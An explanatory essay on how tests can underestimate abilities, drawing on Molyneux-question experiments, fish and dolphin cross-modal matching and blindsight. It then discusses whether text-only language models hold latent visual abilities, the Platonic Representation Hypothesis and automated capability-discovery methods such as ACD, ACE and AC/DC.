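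The question matters to philosophers because the person has had no chance to learn how felt shapes look. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* argues that if they succeeded at once, it would have to be because sight and touch share a spatial structure.

Richard Held and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five young people in India, aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with cloudy corneas, and before treatment they could do little more than tell light from dark. Within 48 hours of surgery on the first eye, the researchers gave them matching tests with 20 pairs of large, simple shapes from a children's toy set. The participants felt or saw one shape and then chose which of two shapes matched it, so chance was 50%.

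They averaged 98% when they felt both the first shape and the choices, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and had to find it by sight, they averaged 58%, and none of them did significantly better than guessing.

The researchers were able to retest three of them with new shapes, one after five days, one after a week and one after nearly five months. None had received training in between. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that by then they were right about 80% of the time when recognising by sight an object they had touched. The connection between touch and sight was therefore not available when they first began to see, but ordinary experience could build it quickly.

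Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the participants may not yet have been able to see the shapes properly. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that the participants could have matched one seen object to another by a low-level feature, such as the number of lines. They could then have scored highly when matching objects by sight without having the kind of visual representation that Molyneux had in mind. Held and colleagues had considered a related possibility, that the participants' three-dimensional vision improved between the tests, but thought it unlikely because such learning usually takes months. They preferred the explanation that the participants came to use corners, edges and curves, which they could both see and feel.

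Whoever is right about Molyneux, the experiment shows that a matching test can badly underestimate an ability. The participants scored 98% when they used touch throughout, so they could clearly recognise shapes by touch. An evaluator who could score only visual choices would have seen 58% and might have concluded that they lacked this ability.

### What a failure means

The same thing happened with elephantnose fish. In their follow-up, Schumacher and colleagues trained five fish to tell a sphere from another shape using both vision and the electric sense, then tested each sense alone. All five scored over 93% with the electric sense. With vision alone, three scored between 41% and 53%, so they appeared unable to do the task by sight.

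The researchers then cut the nerve connection to the electric organ in two of those three fish, so they could no longer produce electric pulses. In the same visual test, these fish scored 80% and 82%. An earlier sham operation, which cut only the skin, had made no difference. The fish had been able to tell the shapes apart by sight all along, but while their electric sense was working, it detected nothing where they saw an object, and at such short range they relied on it over their eyes.

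The researchers also trained intact fish to do the task using only vision, which took 29 to 36 days. Fish without electric pulses learned it in five to seven days. An evaluator who stopped training the intact fish after three weeks would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't learn the task by vision.

Sometimes a failure is due to the stimulus. Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2021), in *Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation*, trained a dolphin named Ginsan to examine a shape by echolocation and then find it by sight. With shapes made from air-filled pipes, he chose correctly 92.7% of the time among four options, where chance is 25%. When the same shapes were made from other materials, he still scored 88.5% with air-filled pipes wrapped in foam, but only 62.5% with water-filled pipes and 58.3% with rows of foam balls, even with only two options. Over 48 trials with each of those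 last two materials, guessing would produce scores at least that high about 6% and 16% of the time, respectively.

Ginsan still had the ability to match shapes. In a computer simulation, most of the sound passed through the water-filled pipes, leaving only a faint echo, while the foam balls scattered it in many directions. The researchers ran the four sets of trials at different times, so his training may have made some difference, but poor echoes are the more likely cause. If the researchers had started with water-filled pipes, they might have concluded that dolphins cannot match shapes across these senses.

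A failed match is weak evidence that the subject lacks the ability, because the failure could come from any of several steps: perceiving the object through the first sense, remembering it, relating it to what the second sense provides, understanding the task or making the choice. Suppose half of the subjects with an ability pass a matching test, and 1% of those without it pass by luck. An evaluator who begins with even odds should put the chance that a subject has the ability at 98% after a pass and 34% after a failure.

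Checking the other steps makes a failure more informative. If the evaluator improved the test until 95% of subjects with the ability passed, a failure would leave only about a 5% chance that the ability was present. Tests within each sense check some of these steps by showing that the subject understands the task and can tell the objects apart, but they cannot show that it can connect the two senses.

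### Blindsight

A similar gap can appear within a single sense. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, often report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Some can still respond correctly to objects there, an ability called blindsight. Researchers detect it with forced-choice tests, in which patients must pick one of the permitted answers even if they feel they are guessing.

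*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments by Weiskrantz and colleagues with a patient known as DB. They flashed a light in his blind area and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements corresponded only weakly to the light's position. He was much more accurate when he pointed, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. An evaluator would therefore have found no ability from DB's reports, a little from his eye movements and much more from his pointing.

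One objection is that such patients do see something, but so faintly that they are reluctant to call it seeing. *The nature of blindsight* notes that some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. If the wording affects the results, some of the apparent blindness may be caution about what to report as seeing.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates caution from the ability to detect something. The evidence that reaches an observer varies from trial to trial, and is stronger on average when a light is present. The observer answers "yes" when it exceeds some threshold, or criterion. A cautious observer sets this high. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, researchers can calculate sensitivity as

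*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is how often the observer says "yes" when the light is present, and *F* is how often they say "yes" when it is absent. The function *z* converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a patient says "yes" on 10% of trials with a light and 1% of trials without one. Then *d′* is −1.28 + 2.33, or about 1.05. In the standard model, an observer with that sensitivity would be right about 77% of the time if forced to say which of two displays contained the light. So a patient could deny seeing nine lights out of ten purely out of caution and still do well on forced choice.

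But caution cannot explain every possible result. Moving the criterion changes *H* and *F* together and leaves *d′* the same, so if caution were the whole explanation, a patient's yes-or-no answers would give the same *d′* as their forced choices. Suppose another patient also gets 77% on forced choice but says "yes" on 5% of trials whether or not there is a light, so that the *d′* of their reports is zero. This patient would be using information in forced choice that they do not use in their reports, which is what blindsight is supposed to involve. To make this comparison, researchers must include trials with no light and count the false alarms.

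Other researchers replace yes-or-no reports of awareness with finer scales. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but their third experiment suggested that her performance depended on weak conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient called SL on orientation, colour, contrast and motion, and found that whether she appeared to have blindsight depended on how they measured her awareness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seemed to disappear when patients could choose among four levels of experience, from none to clear, but it does not rule out real blindsight.

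These results cast doubt on whether the patients' vision is unconscious, but not on their ability to distinguish stimuli. DB could tell an X from an O whether he saw nothing or saw something too faint to mention. Either way, forced choice found an ability that yes-or-no reports had missed.

### When a matching test works

A subject can match an object across two senses only if something in its mind or brain lets it compare them. In elephantnose fish, the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, may contribute to this comparison. *The Mormyrid Optic Tectum Is a Topographic Interface* identifies it as a place where the electric and visual systems meet. The newly sighted participants in India apparently lacked a usable connection between senses at first, although each sense alone worked well enough for simple matching.

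Even an established connection between two senses may work better in one direction. Toby averaged 79% when he examined an object by echolocation and chose by sight, but only 65% when he examined it by sight and chose by echolocation. Harley and DeLong suggest that such differences arise when a feature that stands out in one sense is faint or missing in the other. An evaluator should therefore test both directions where possible.

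The subject also needs a way to show what it has detected. An elephantnose fish can swim through an opening, and a bee can land on a cube. DB's case shows why it is worth trying several kinds of response, since he was much more accurate when pointing with his finger than when moving his eyes.

Finally, matching can reveal an ability only if the evaluator can score the choice. Ginsan's air-filled and water-filled pipes looked alike but returned very different echoes. Even if he heard the difference, he could not have shown it by choosing between the pipes by sight. A picture or model of the pipes' outside would not have helped, because the difference was inside them.

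An evaluator can still study that kind of difference by testing within the hidden sense and checking the answers against physical measurements. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that dolphins can distinguish, from 8 metres away, aluminium cylinders whose walls differ in thickness by only 0.23 mm.

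## Do language models trained only on text have visual and auditory abilities that text tests miss?

The animals and people in the matching experiments already had both senses. A language model trained only on text cannot take in a photograph or a recording, so it cannot take a visual test. But engineers can connect it to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and train the two to work together. The combined system often learns to answer questions about pictures from a fairly small amount of visual training, which suggests that the text model already had something useful that written tests had not measured.

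### Adding vision to a text model

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied what the text contributes by training language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained each size on eight amounts of web text, from none to 100 billion tokens.

Every model then got the same visual training, in two stages. First, the researchers froze the language model and the vision encoder, and trained only a small connecting network on a million captioned images. This network learned to convert the encoder's output into a form the language model could use. Second, they fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with images. They then tested the models on 16 public benchmarks, divided into four groups.

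| Type of task | What it involves | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| General | Everyday questions about pictures | Improved with both model size and amount of text |
| Knowledge | Science and mathematics questions with pictures | Improved with both |
| Text and charts | Reading words, tables and graphs in images | Depended much more on model size than on amount of text |
| Vision-centric | Counting, spatial relations, visual puzzles | Largest models gained most from more text, while small ones levelled off early |

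In further experiments, Han and colleagues varied the content of the text while keeping the model at 3 billion parameters and the text at 30 billion tokens. Visual scores rose as they increased the share of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, up to about 75% of the total. Text that described visible things also helped, but a small amount gave most of the benefit. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Many questions about pictures mostly require the model to compare things or apply a rule once the encoder has processed the image, which may be why code prepares a model for them better than descriptions of pictures do.

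Other results suggest that reasoning carries over from text. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without captions. More reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy tasks in much the same way with all three encoders, but its effect on perception varied by encoder. When they removed perception examples from the visual training, scores fell most on general questions and on reading text and charts. Removing reasoning examples had only small or modest effects. Perception therefore seems to depend more on the encoder and the visual training, and reasoning more on the text.

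The transferred reasoning was still weak. When Han and colleagues asked for explanations, an AI judge rated 4.52% as logically sound for a model whose training text contained no code reasoning, and 9.52% for one trained only on code reasoning. The second model's explanations were also more than six times longer, which may partly reflect the style of code.

Some of the improvement on picture questions may come from what the model has read rather than from vision. For example, a model can guess that a banana is yellow without looking at the picture. Han and colleagues note that models can exploit language in this way. An evaluator can measure the effect by asking the same questions without the pictures.

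### Did the visual training reveal an ability or teach it?

A high score after visual training doesn't show that the text model had any visual ability beforehand, because it could have learned everything it needed from 2 million questions about images. There is also no earlier score to compare with, since the model could not take the test before the training.

The models that had read no text provide the necessary control. They began with random parameters and went through the same visual training, with the same encoder and the examples in the same order. Their scores therefore show what that training can achieve without any earlier learning from text. The contribution of the text is

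score with text and visual training − score with visual training alone.

Suppose a model pretrained on text scores 40% after visual training, and a model given only the visual training scores 25%. The 15-point difference depends on what the first model learned from text. If both models scored 40%, the visual training would have taught the whole skill. In Han and colleagues' experiment, performance generally rose as the amount of text increased from zero, so the visual training alone cannot explain the results.

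However, a model trained on no text may also fail to understand the questions. Han and colleagues partly dealt with this by including 1.5 million text-only instructions in the second stage and extracting the intended answer from rambling replies. But those instructions are a poor substitute for billions of tokens of ordinary text. The experiments that varied the content of the text control better for language, because every model in them was trained on the same amount of text.

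The text may also have made the models faster learners without giving them the skill. To test this, an evaluator can leave the skill out of the visual training and see whether it appears anyway. Han and colleagues came close by removing all the examples they had classified as reasoning. Performance on reasoning-heavy tasks fell only modestly, which is the best evidence in the study that the visual training revealed an ability rather than teaching it. There is no similar evidence for perception, where removing the relevant examples lowered performance the most.

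### Measuring similarity inside two models

Researchers can also look for visual structure in a text model without attaching an encoder. They show pictures to a vision model and give the matching captions to a language model. Each model represents an item as a point in a space with many dimensions, and similar items tend to be close together. The two spaces have different dimensions, so researchers can't compare the points directly, but they can check whether the same items are neighbours in both.

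The mutual nearest-neighbour score does this. For each item *i*, let *V*(*i*) be the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in the vision model and *L*(*i*) the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in the language model. With *n* items, the score is

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ |*V*(*i*) ∩ *L*(*i*)| / *k*,

where |*V*(*i*) ∩ *L*(*i*)| is the number of neighbours that the two sets share. A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no item shares any.

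For example, with *k* = 1 and captioned pictures of an orange, a basketball and a banana, the vision model might put the orange closest to the basketball because both are round, while the language model might put it closest to the banana because both are fruit.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Basketball | Banana | 0 |
| Basketball | Orange | Orange | 1 |
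| Banana | Orange | Orange | 1 |

The score is 2/3, but two unrelated models would score 1/2 on average, because each item has only two possible neighbours. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1). Most studies use about 1,000 items and 10 neighbours, so chance is about 0.01.

### Asking a text model to "see" or "hear"

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, used this score to test whether a prompt can make a text model's internal representations more like those of a vision or audio model. They gave captions to Qwen3 models trained only on text and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The models wrote a continuation, usually 128 tokens long. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity while it wrote and compared the result with the representations of DINOv2 and of BEATs, a network trained on natural sounds.

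In the largest model, a prompt to "see" increased similarity to DINOv2 and reduced similarity to BEATs, and a prompt to "hear" did the opposite. This happened only when the model generated text. While it was reading the prompt, the same cues reduced similarity. Similarity rose with longer continuations up to 256 tokens, but by 512 the text could drift off the subject and similarity could fall.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice served inside an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, it wrote about the rice, the omelette and possible toppings. The nearest neighbours then included other plates of food, as they did in the vision model.

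Wang and colleagues tested whether the cue worked simply by adding visual words, and found that the words had to suit the scene. Similarity to the vision model fell when they added ten random visual attributes that could describe any object to each caption, and it fell further when they replaced the captions entirely with random attributes. Similarity also fell when they rewrote the models' continuations to remove sensory words, so visual language did matter.

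The model can only guess what suits the scene, though. It listed shrimp as a possible topping, but the rice caption doesn't mention shrimp. Another caption, "MOLA map of Suess", belonged to a map of part of Mars. Asked to imagine seeing it, the model speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the similarity fell.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the cue helped a text model answer questions about images. A small vision-language model described each image, and the text model answered yes-or-no questions from the description alone. Asking the text model to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy on 2,334 questions from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers. Accuracy did not improve in categories that mainly test reasoning, such as arithmetic and translation.

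This is a small gain in using a description, since another model had already looked at the image. Mahran's axiom implies that no prompt can help the text model tell apart two photographs that have the same description. If a caption says only "a dog", the model can imagine the dog facing left, but it cannot tell which way the dog in the photograph faces.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

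Text might prepare a model for vision because words and images both carry information about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever type of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, with pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same objects.

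Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Training on more tasks should narrow the options, because fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger models are more likely to learn the best of the remaining representations. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should further reduce the differences between models.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, and every sensor gives each event its own unique observation. Some common training methods teach a model to judge whether two observations tend to occur together. With enough data, such a model learns to represent the similarity of observations *a* and *b*, up to a constant, as

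log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

*P*(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are how often each occurs. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%. The ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1), or 5, so the similarity is log 5. A model trained on pictures and one trained on words would both learn a similarity of log 5, because in this world words occur exactly when the things they name do.

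The evidence from real models was more modest. Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher nearest-neighbour scores with vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also reproduced an earlier finding that when a model learns from text which colour words appear in similar contexts, the distances between those words resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Counting which colours appear together in photographs gives a similar arrangement.

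Huh and colleagues accept that a text model cannot immediately process raw images. They compare this to Molyneux's question, and expect that a model, like the newly sighted children in India, would need some visual experience before it could connect images with text. They also recognise that real sensors don't all carry the same information. For example, a sentence can't fully convey a total eclipse, nor can a photograph clearly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

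### How much do the representations really converge?

Several later studies support at least some convergence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, review similarities between models of images, language and speech. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share meanings that reflect fairly subtle human judgements. Researchers mainly dispute how detailed the agreement is and whether it keeps increasing as models improve.

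*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the way researchers measure similarity can make larger models look more alike. Some measures rise by chance when representations have more dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks get more chances at a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole procedure many times with the captions shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. They set *τ* at the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score is *s* and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

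After this correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures of overall structure. For one such measure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about the distances between them.

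Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbour result shows detailed agreement. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the nearest neighbour in a language model may be a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items and kept *k* at 10, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

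Some drop in the score is expected, because agreeing on the closest ten items is harder when there are millions of candidates. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models remained much more similar under the same test. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow to 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference.

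They also tested newer language models and found that higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with the expected increase in similarity to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the captions were partly responsible. With clean, detailed captions, similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, the test of broad academic knowledge, across 21 language models. The correlation was still 0.59 when they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics benchmark. These results support part of the original trend, but Herbst and colleagues used collections of 1,024 items, so their results do not address the finding about detail in larger collections.

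Philosophical critics question the inference from similar representations to a shared model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) finds this inference unmotivated and notes that the proof depends on every sensor giving a one-to-one view of events. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation. This objection applies more strongly to the measures of overall structure than to the neighbour score, which passed the shuffling test. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the models broadly represent the same kinds of things as alike, and a text model could acquire that much without learning to perceive anything.

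### Similar structure without a usable ability

Herbst and colleagues also compared these scores with those of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Some pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own image and text representations did. CLIP can still pick out the caption that belongs to a picture, because it places both in the same space. The separately trained models can do this only after someone builds a connection between them.

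The score therefore measures something that could make a connection easier to learn. Herbst and colleagues cite work in which researchers joined separate models using small extra layers and a limited number of matching pairs, and the result outperformed CLIP. But the nearest-neighbour calculation uses the correct pairing of pictures and captions, which the researchers supply, so neither model has to work it out.

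Herbst and colleagues found the best matches in the later layers of the networks but never in the final one. A language model's answers come from its final layer, so structure that a researcher can measure inside the model may have little influence on what it writes. Similarly, vision-language models can encode the right answer internally and still give a wrong one.

### What text models know about the senses

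Direct comparisons between models and people suggest that text leaves out a good deal. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models represent about 4,442 concepts, looking at features that depend on the senses or movement and features that do not, such as emotional qualities. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models resembled people most on the non-sensory features, less on sensory ones and least on those related to movement.

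Models that had also trained on images, such as GPT-4, resembled people more than text-only models such as GPT-3.5 did. Images may supply what text lacks, but GPT-4 was also newer and better in general. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on images, for the same reason that Han and colleagues needed their zero-text models.

Results also depend on the type of question. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models two kinds of question about words. In the first, the models rated how strongly they related a word to things such as colour, sound, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.76, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89. In the second, the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers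 into categories and compared how often people and models used each one. The highest correlation was 0.37, compared with a ceiling of about 0.97.

Several of these models accept images as input, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of learning from text. But it shows that a model may have information about sensory and emotional associations and rarely use it unless prompted for it. A battery with only open-ended questions would have underestimated how much of this information the models had.

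Xie and Alanwar (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results with the successes on colour. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, they argue that text contains the relations between words but not the sensory content that people attach to them. A model can learn from text that orange is more like red than like blue without having any of the sensory content that a person has when looking at an orange. People born blind are in a partly similar position. They learn a lot from language about what animals look like, and their knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most features, but least well on colour.

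### What a text battery can miss

Whether a text battery has missed a visual ability depends on what the evaluator counts as the system being tested. The text model alone has no visual ability. A system built by attaching an image encoder to the model and doing some further training may have one, but a text battery would miss it because it contains no images. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model's parameters publicly should probably count such systems, since anyone who downloads the parameters could attach an encoder.

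It is also unclear how well text scores predict the combined system's performance. Han and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of text. The model with the highest text accuracy (53.0%) scored 32.4% on visual questions, and the model with the lowest (52.1%) scored 33.4%. These differences are small enough to be noise. In a larger run with 7-billion-parameter models, the model that did better on visual questions also did slightly better on text. Text tests are more likely to predict the reasoning part of visual performance than the perception part, because perception depends on an encoder that text tests don't involve.

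A more direct approach is to attach an image encoder to the language model and test the combined system on images, using Han and colleagues' control to show how much of the result comes from the text. If the system fails to read a road sign, the encoder may have lost the letters before the language model received anything, and the failure would then be weak evidence about the language model. For that reason, it is worth trying several encoders.

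The evidence for hearing is more indirect. Wang and colleagues found that text models resembled audio encoders less than vision encoders, possibly because the audio encoder had learned features such as rhythm and timbre that people rarely describe in words. Versions of the audio encoder fine-tuned on labelled sounds were much more similar to the text models. Koepke and colleagues found that better language models were no closer to an audio model than weaker ones, although the short captions may have limited the result. Han and colleagues tested only still images. Repeating their experiment with an audio encoder would show whether text also prepares a model to use sound.

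The same method could work for other kinds of input, but it needs an encoder for that input, data to train the connection, and questions with known answers. An evaluator must therefore already have some idea of which sense to test.

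## Can open-ended exploration find abilities nobody thought to test?

A text battery cannot reveal a model's visual abilities unless somebody thinks to attach an image encoder. Open-ended exploration is meant to depend less on evaluators guessing which abilities a model might have. The evaluator keeps generating new tasks, or gives the model a loosely defined job and studies what happens, instead of fixing the test items in advance.

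### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the work of inventing tests to a language model. Their method, ACD, has a "scientist" model that writes the tasks and a subject model that attempts them. The same model can play both parts. ACD repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. At the start, the archive contains only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
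2. The scientist proposes a new family of tasks and writes it as a Python program, with specific problems, instructions for the subject and a way to score the replies. It checks the program for errors, sees how easily the subject solves the problems, and adjusts the difficulty.
3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the archived tasks closest to the proposal. The scientist compares them and discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new".
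4. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. A program scores tasks with a single correct answer, and a GPT-4o judge scores the others. The task then joins the archive, as a capability if the subject consistently solves it or a failure mode if it consistently fails.

GPT-4o served as both scientist and subject, and 5,000 rounds, or "generations", produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, including puzzles, code, legal texts and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog". GPT-4o is long out of date, so these results now matter mainly as a demonstration of the method.

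Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the tasks and the scoring. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To measure how well the automated scores agreed with human judgement, the researchers used

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of answers that both the judge and the people accepted, *FP* the number that only the judge accepted, and *FN* the number that only the people accepted. The result was 0.86. A judge would get this score if, for example, people accepted 100 answers and the judge accepted 90 of those plus 20 others.

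F1 ignores answers that both the automated judge and people rejected, so a lenient judge can score well. If 75% of all answers were correct, a judge that accepted everything would also score 0.86. The automated judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on tasks that they rated very difficult. Some of those disagreements may be due to human mistakes, but the scoring is still least certain on the hardest tasks, where an unexpected ability would be most interesting.

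### Does it reach the unknown unknowns?

Lu and colleagues write that ordinary benchmarks miss the "unknown unknowns", things their creators do not think to include, and they present ACD as a way to look for them. The claim is fair if it means things the human designers have not thought of. In one run, the scientist model had GPT-4o design a language for an imaginary species that lives in dark water and communicates by echolocation, a task few human test designers would have thought of. GPT-4o produced a system in which echoes from different directions express near and far.

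But the item, like all the tasks in the study, is a single exchange in text, so it doesn't test whether the subject can echolocate. A scientist can propose only tasks it can conceive of, and in ACD it also has to write the test material. It cannot supply a bat's calls or a stranger's unpublished letters, so ACD would miss an ability that shows only when the subject receives such material.

Scoring is a separate limit, because a judge can credit only the successes it recognises. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks like the invented language are extremely difficult to score definitively. This matters less when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a program can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if the scientist could never have found them. ACD could therefore discover that a subject is more capable than the scientist, but only if the scientist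 thinks of the task.

Lu and colleagues also changed the models, which helps to show how much the results depend on the scientist's imagination.

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks in 5,000 generations | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 groups |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | Similar broad categories |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 groups |

A weaker subject failed many more tasks, but the broad task categories stayed much the same. A different scientist more than doubled the number of tasks and added unusual ones, such as problems about quantum-inspired biology. The range of tasks therefore seems to depend more on the scientist than on the subject.

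This comparison is evidence for both sides. A second scientist found kinds of task that the first had missed, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several. Mahran's join criterion suggests the same approach, since an extra observer helps when it separates things that the others merge. But the comparison also shows that GPT-4o had left large areas unexplored after 5,000 generations, and nobody could have identified those areas from its run alone. About 20% of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search was clearly unfinished. Statisticians can use such rates to estimate how much a search has yet to find, but the estimate would cover only tasks that GPT-4o might eventually propose.

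The two scientists may also differ less than it appears from the numbers. Each used its own standard for what counted as new, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have been more lenient. Both models also learned largely from human writing, so they may share gaps that swapping one for the other cannot reveal.

### What later systems changed

Some later systems searched more methodically. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had a scientist model divide a whole subject into areas and then into specific capabilities. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini produced 10 areas, 78 capabilities and 8,529 tasks. Their system, ACE, can save money by testing only some of these capabilities and predicting the results for the rest.

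To choose what to test, ACE places capabilities on a map, with similar descriptions close together. It models a subject's scores with a Gaussian process, which assumes that they change smoothly across the map, so scores on nearby capabilities are strongly correlated. In the simplest case, without noise, the share of variance left unexplained is 1 − *r*². The same formula applies when predicting an untested ability from a battery, but here the correlation *r* comes from the descriptions. One version of ACE always tests the capability with the most remaining variance.

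This is efficient but poorly suited to finding surprises. ACE can only choose from the 78 capabilities on its list. Once it has tested all the close neighbours of a capability, it has little uncertainty left about that capability's score and may stop before testing it. If the subject is unexpectedly good at that capability, ACE will predict an ordinary score with high confidence.

In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) changed both the tasks and the models being tested. Their system, AC/DC, creates new models by combining the parameters of existing ones and adding small random changes. A scientist model makes tasks harder, easier or different, depending on how many of the current models pass them. The researchers want a group of models that can do more together than any one of them can alone, and they measure this by the share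 of questions that at least one model answers correctly.

A group of eight evolved models, each with 7 billion parameters, beat a single 72-billion-parameter model from the same family by 9.78% on this measure. But the group had eight attempts at each question, and it beat eight attempts by one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.61%. In this family, then, most of the advantage over the large model came from extra attempts rather than newly evolved skills. In another family, the lead over repeated attempts was 7.04%.

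AC/DC also checks its tasks more strictly than ACD. The scientist attempts each task itself and revises it if the attempt exposes a mistake, and the system removes any task that no model in the group can solve. These checks help because, as *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns, an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can look like a real failure by the subject. But an evaluator looking for new abilities should keep the unsolved tasks, because some may be sound tasks that only a more capable model can pass.

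Other automated searches start from a more specific target. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, a tool that takes a written description of a failure, such as a model contradicting users for no good reason, and finds many varied examples of it. The examples can be surprising, but a person has to suspect the general problem first.

Searching without a target does not guarantee a new kind of discovery either. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that would make a Qwen model fail multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. Researchers already knew of six families of such rewordings, but did not tell the program generating new ones to use them. The search helped pick out individual rewordings that caused errors, but it did not find a new family.

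A scientist model may also be bad at exploring. *ExplorationBench* (2026) places AI systems in invented worlds and tests whether they can discover the rules and apply them to new tasks. In one world, systems that were told the rules scored 96–100%, higher than any system scored by exploring on its own. So even a scientist model that has the right tools and could recognise an ability may not run the experiments that would reveal it.

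### The case for watching without a test

People can explore too, and they can give a model material that a scientist model could not have written. This is partly how users discovered truesight, a language model's ability to infer who wrote a text, or facts about the writer that the text does not state. For example, a model might infer from a few paragraphs that the writer works in finance and grew up speaking another language.

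*Truesight*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, explains why models might learn to do this without anyone intending it. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, which depends heavily on who is writing. An economist and a schoolchild will probably finish the same sentence differently. A model that can recognise the kind of writer, or the individual, will therefore predict the text better.

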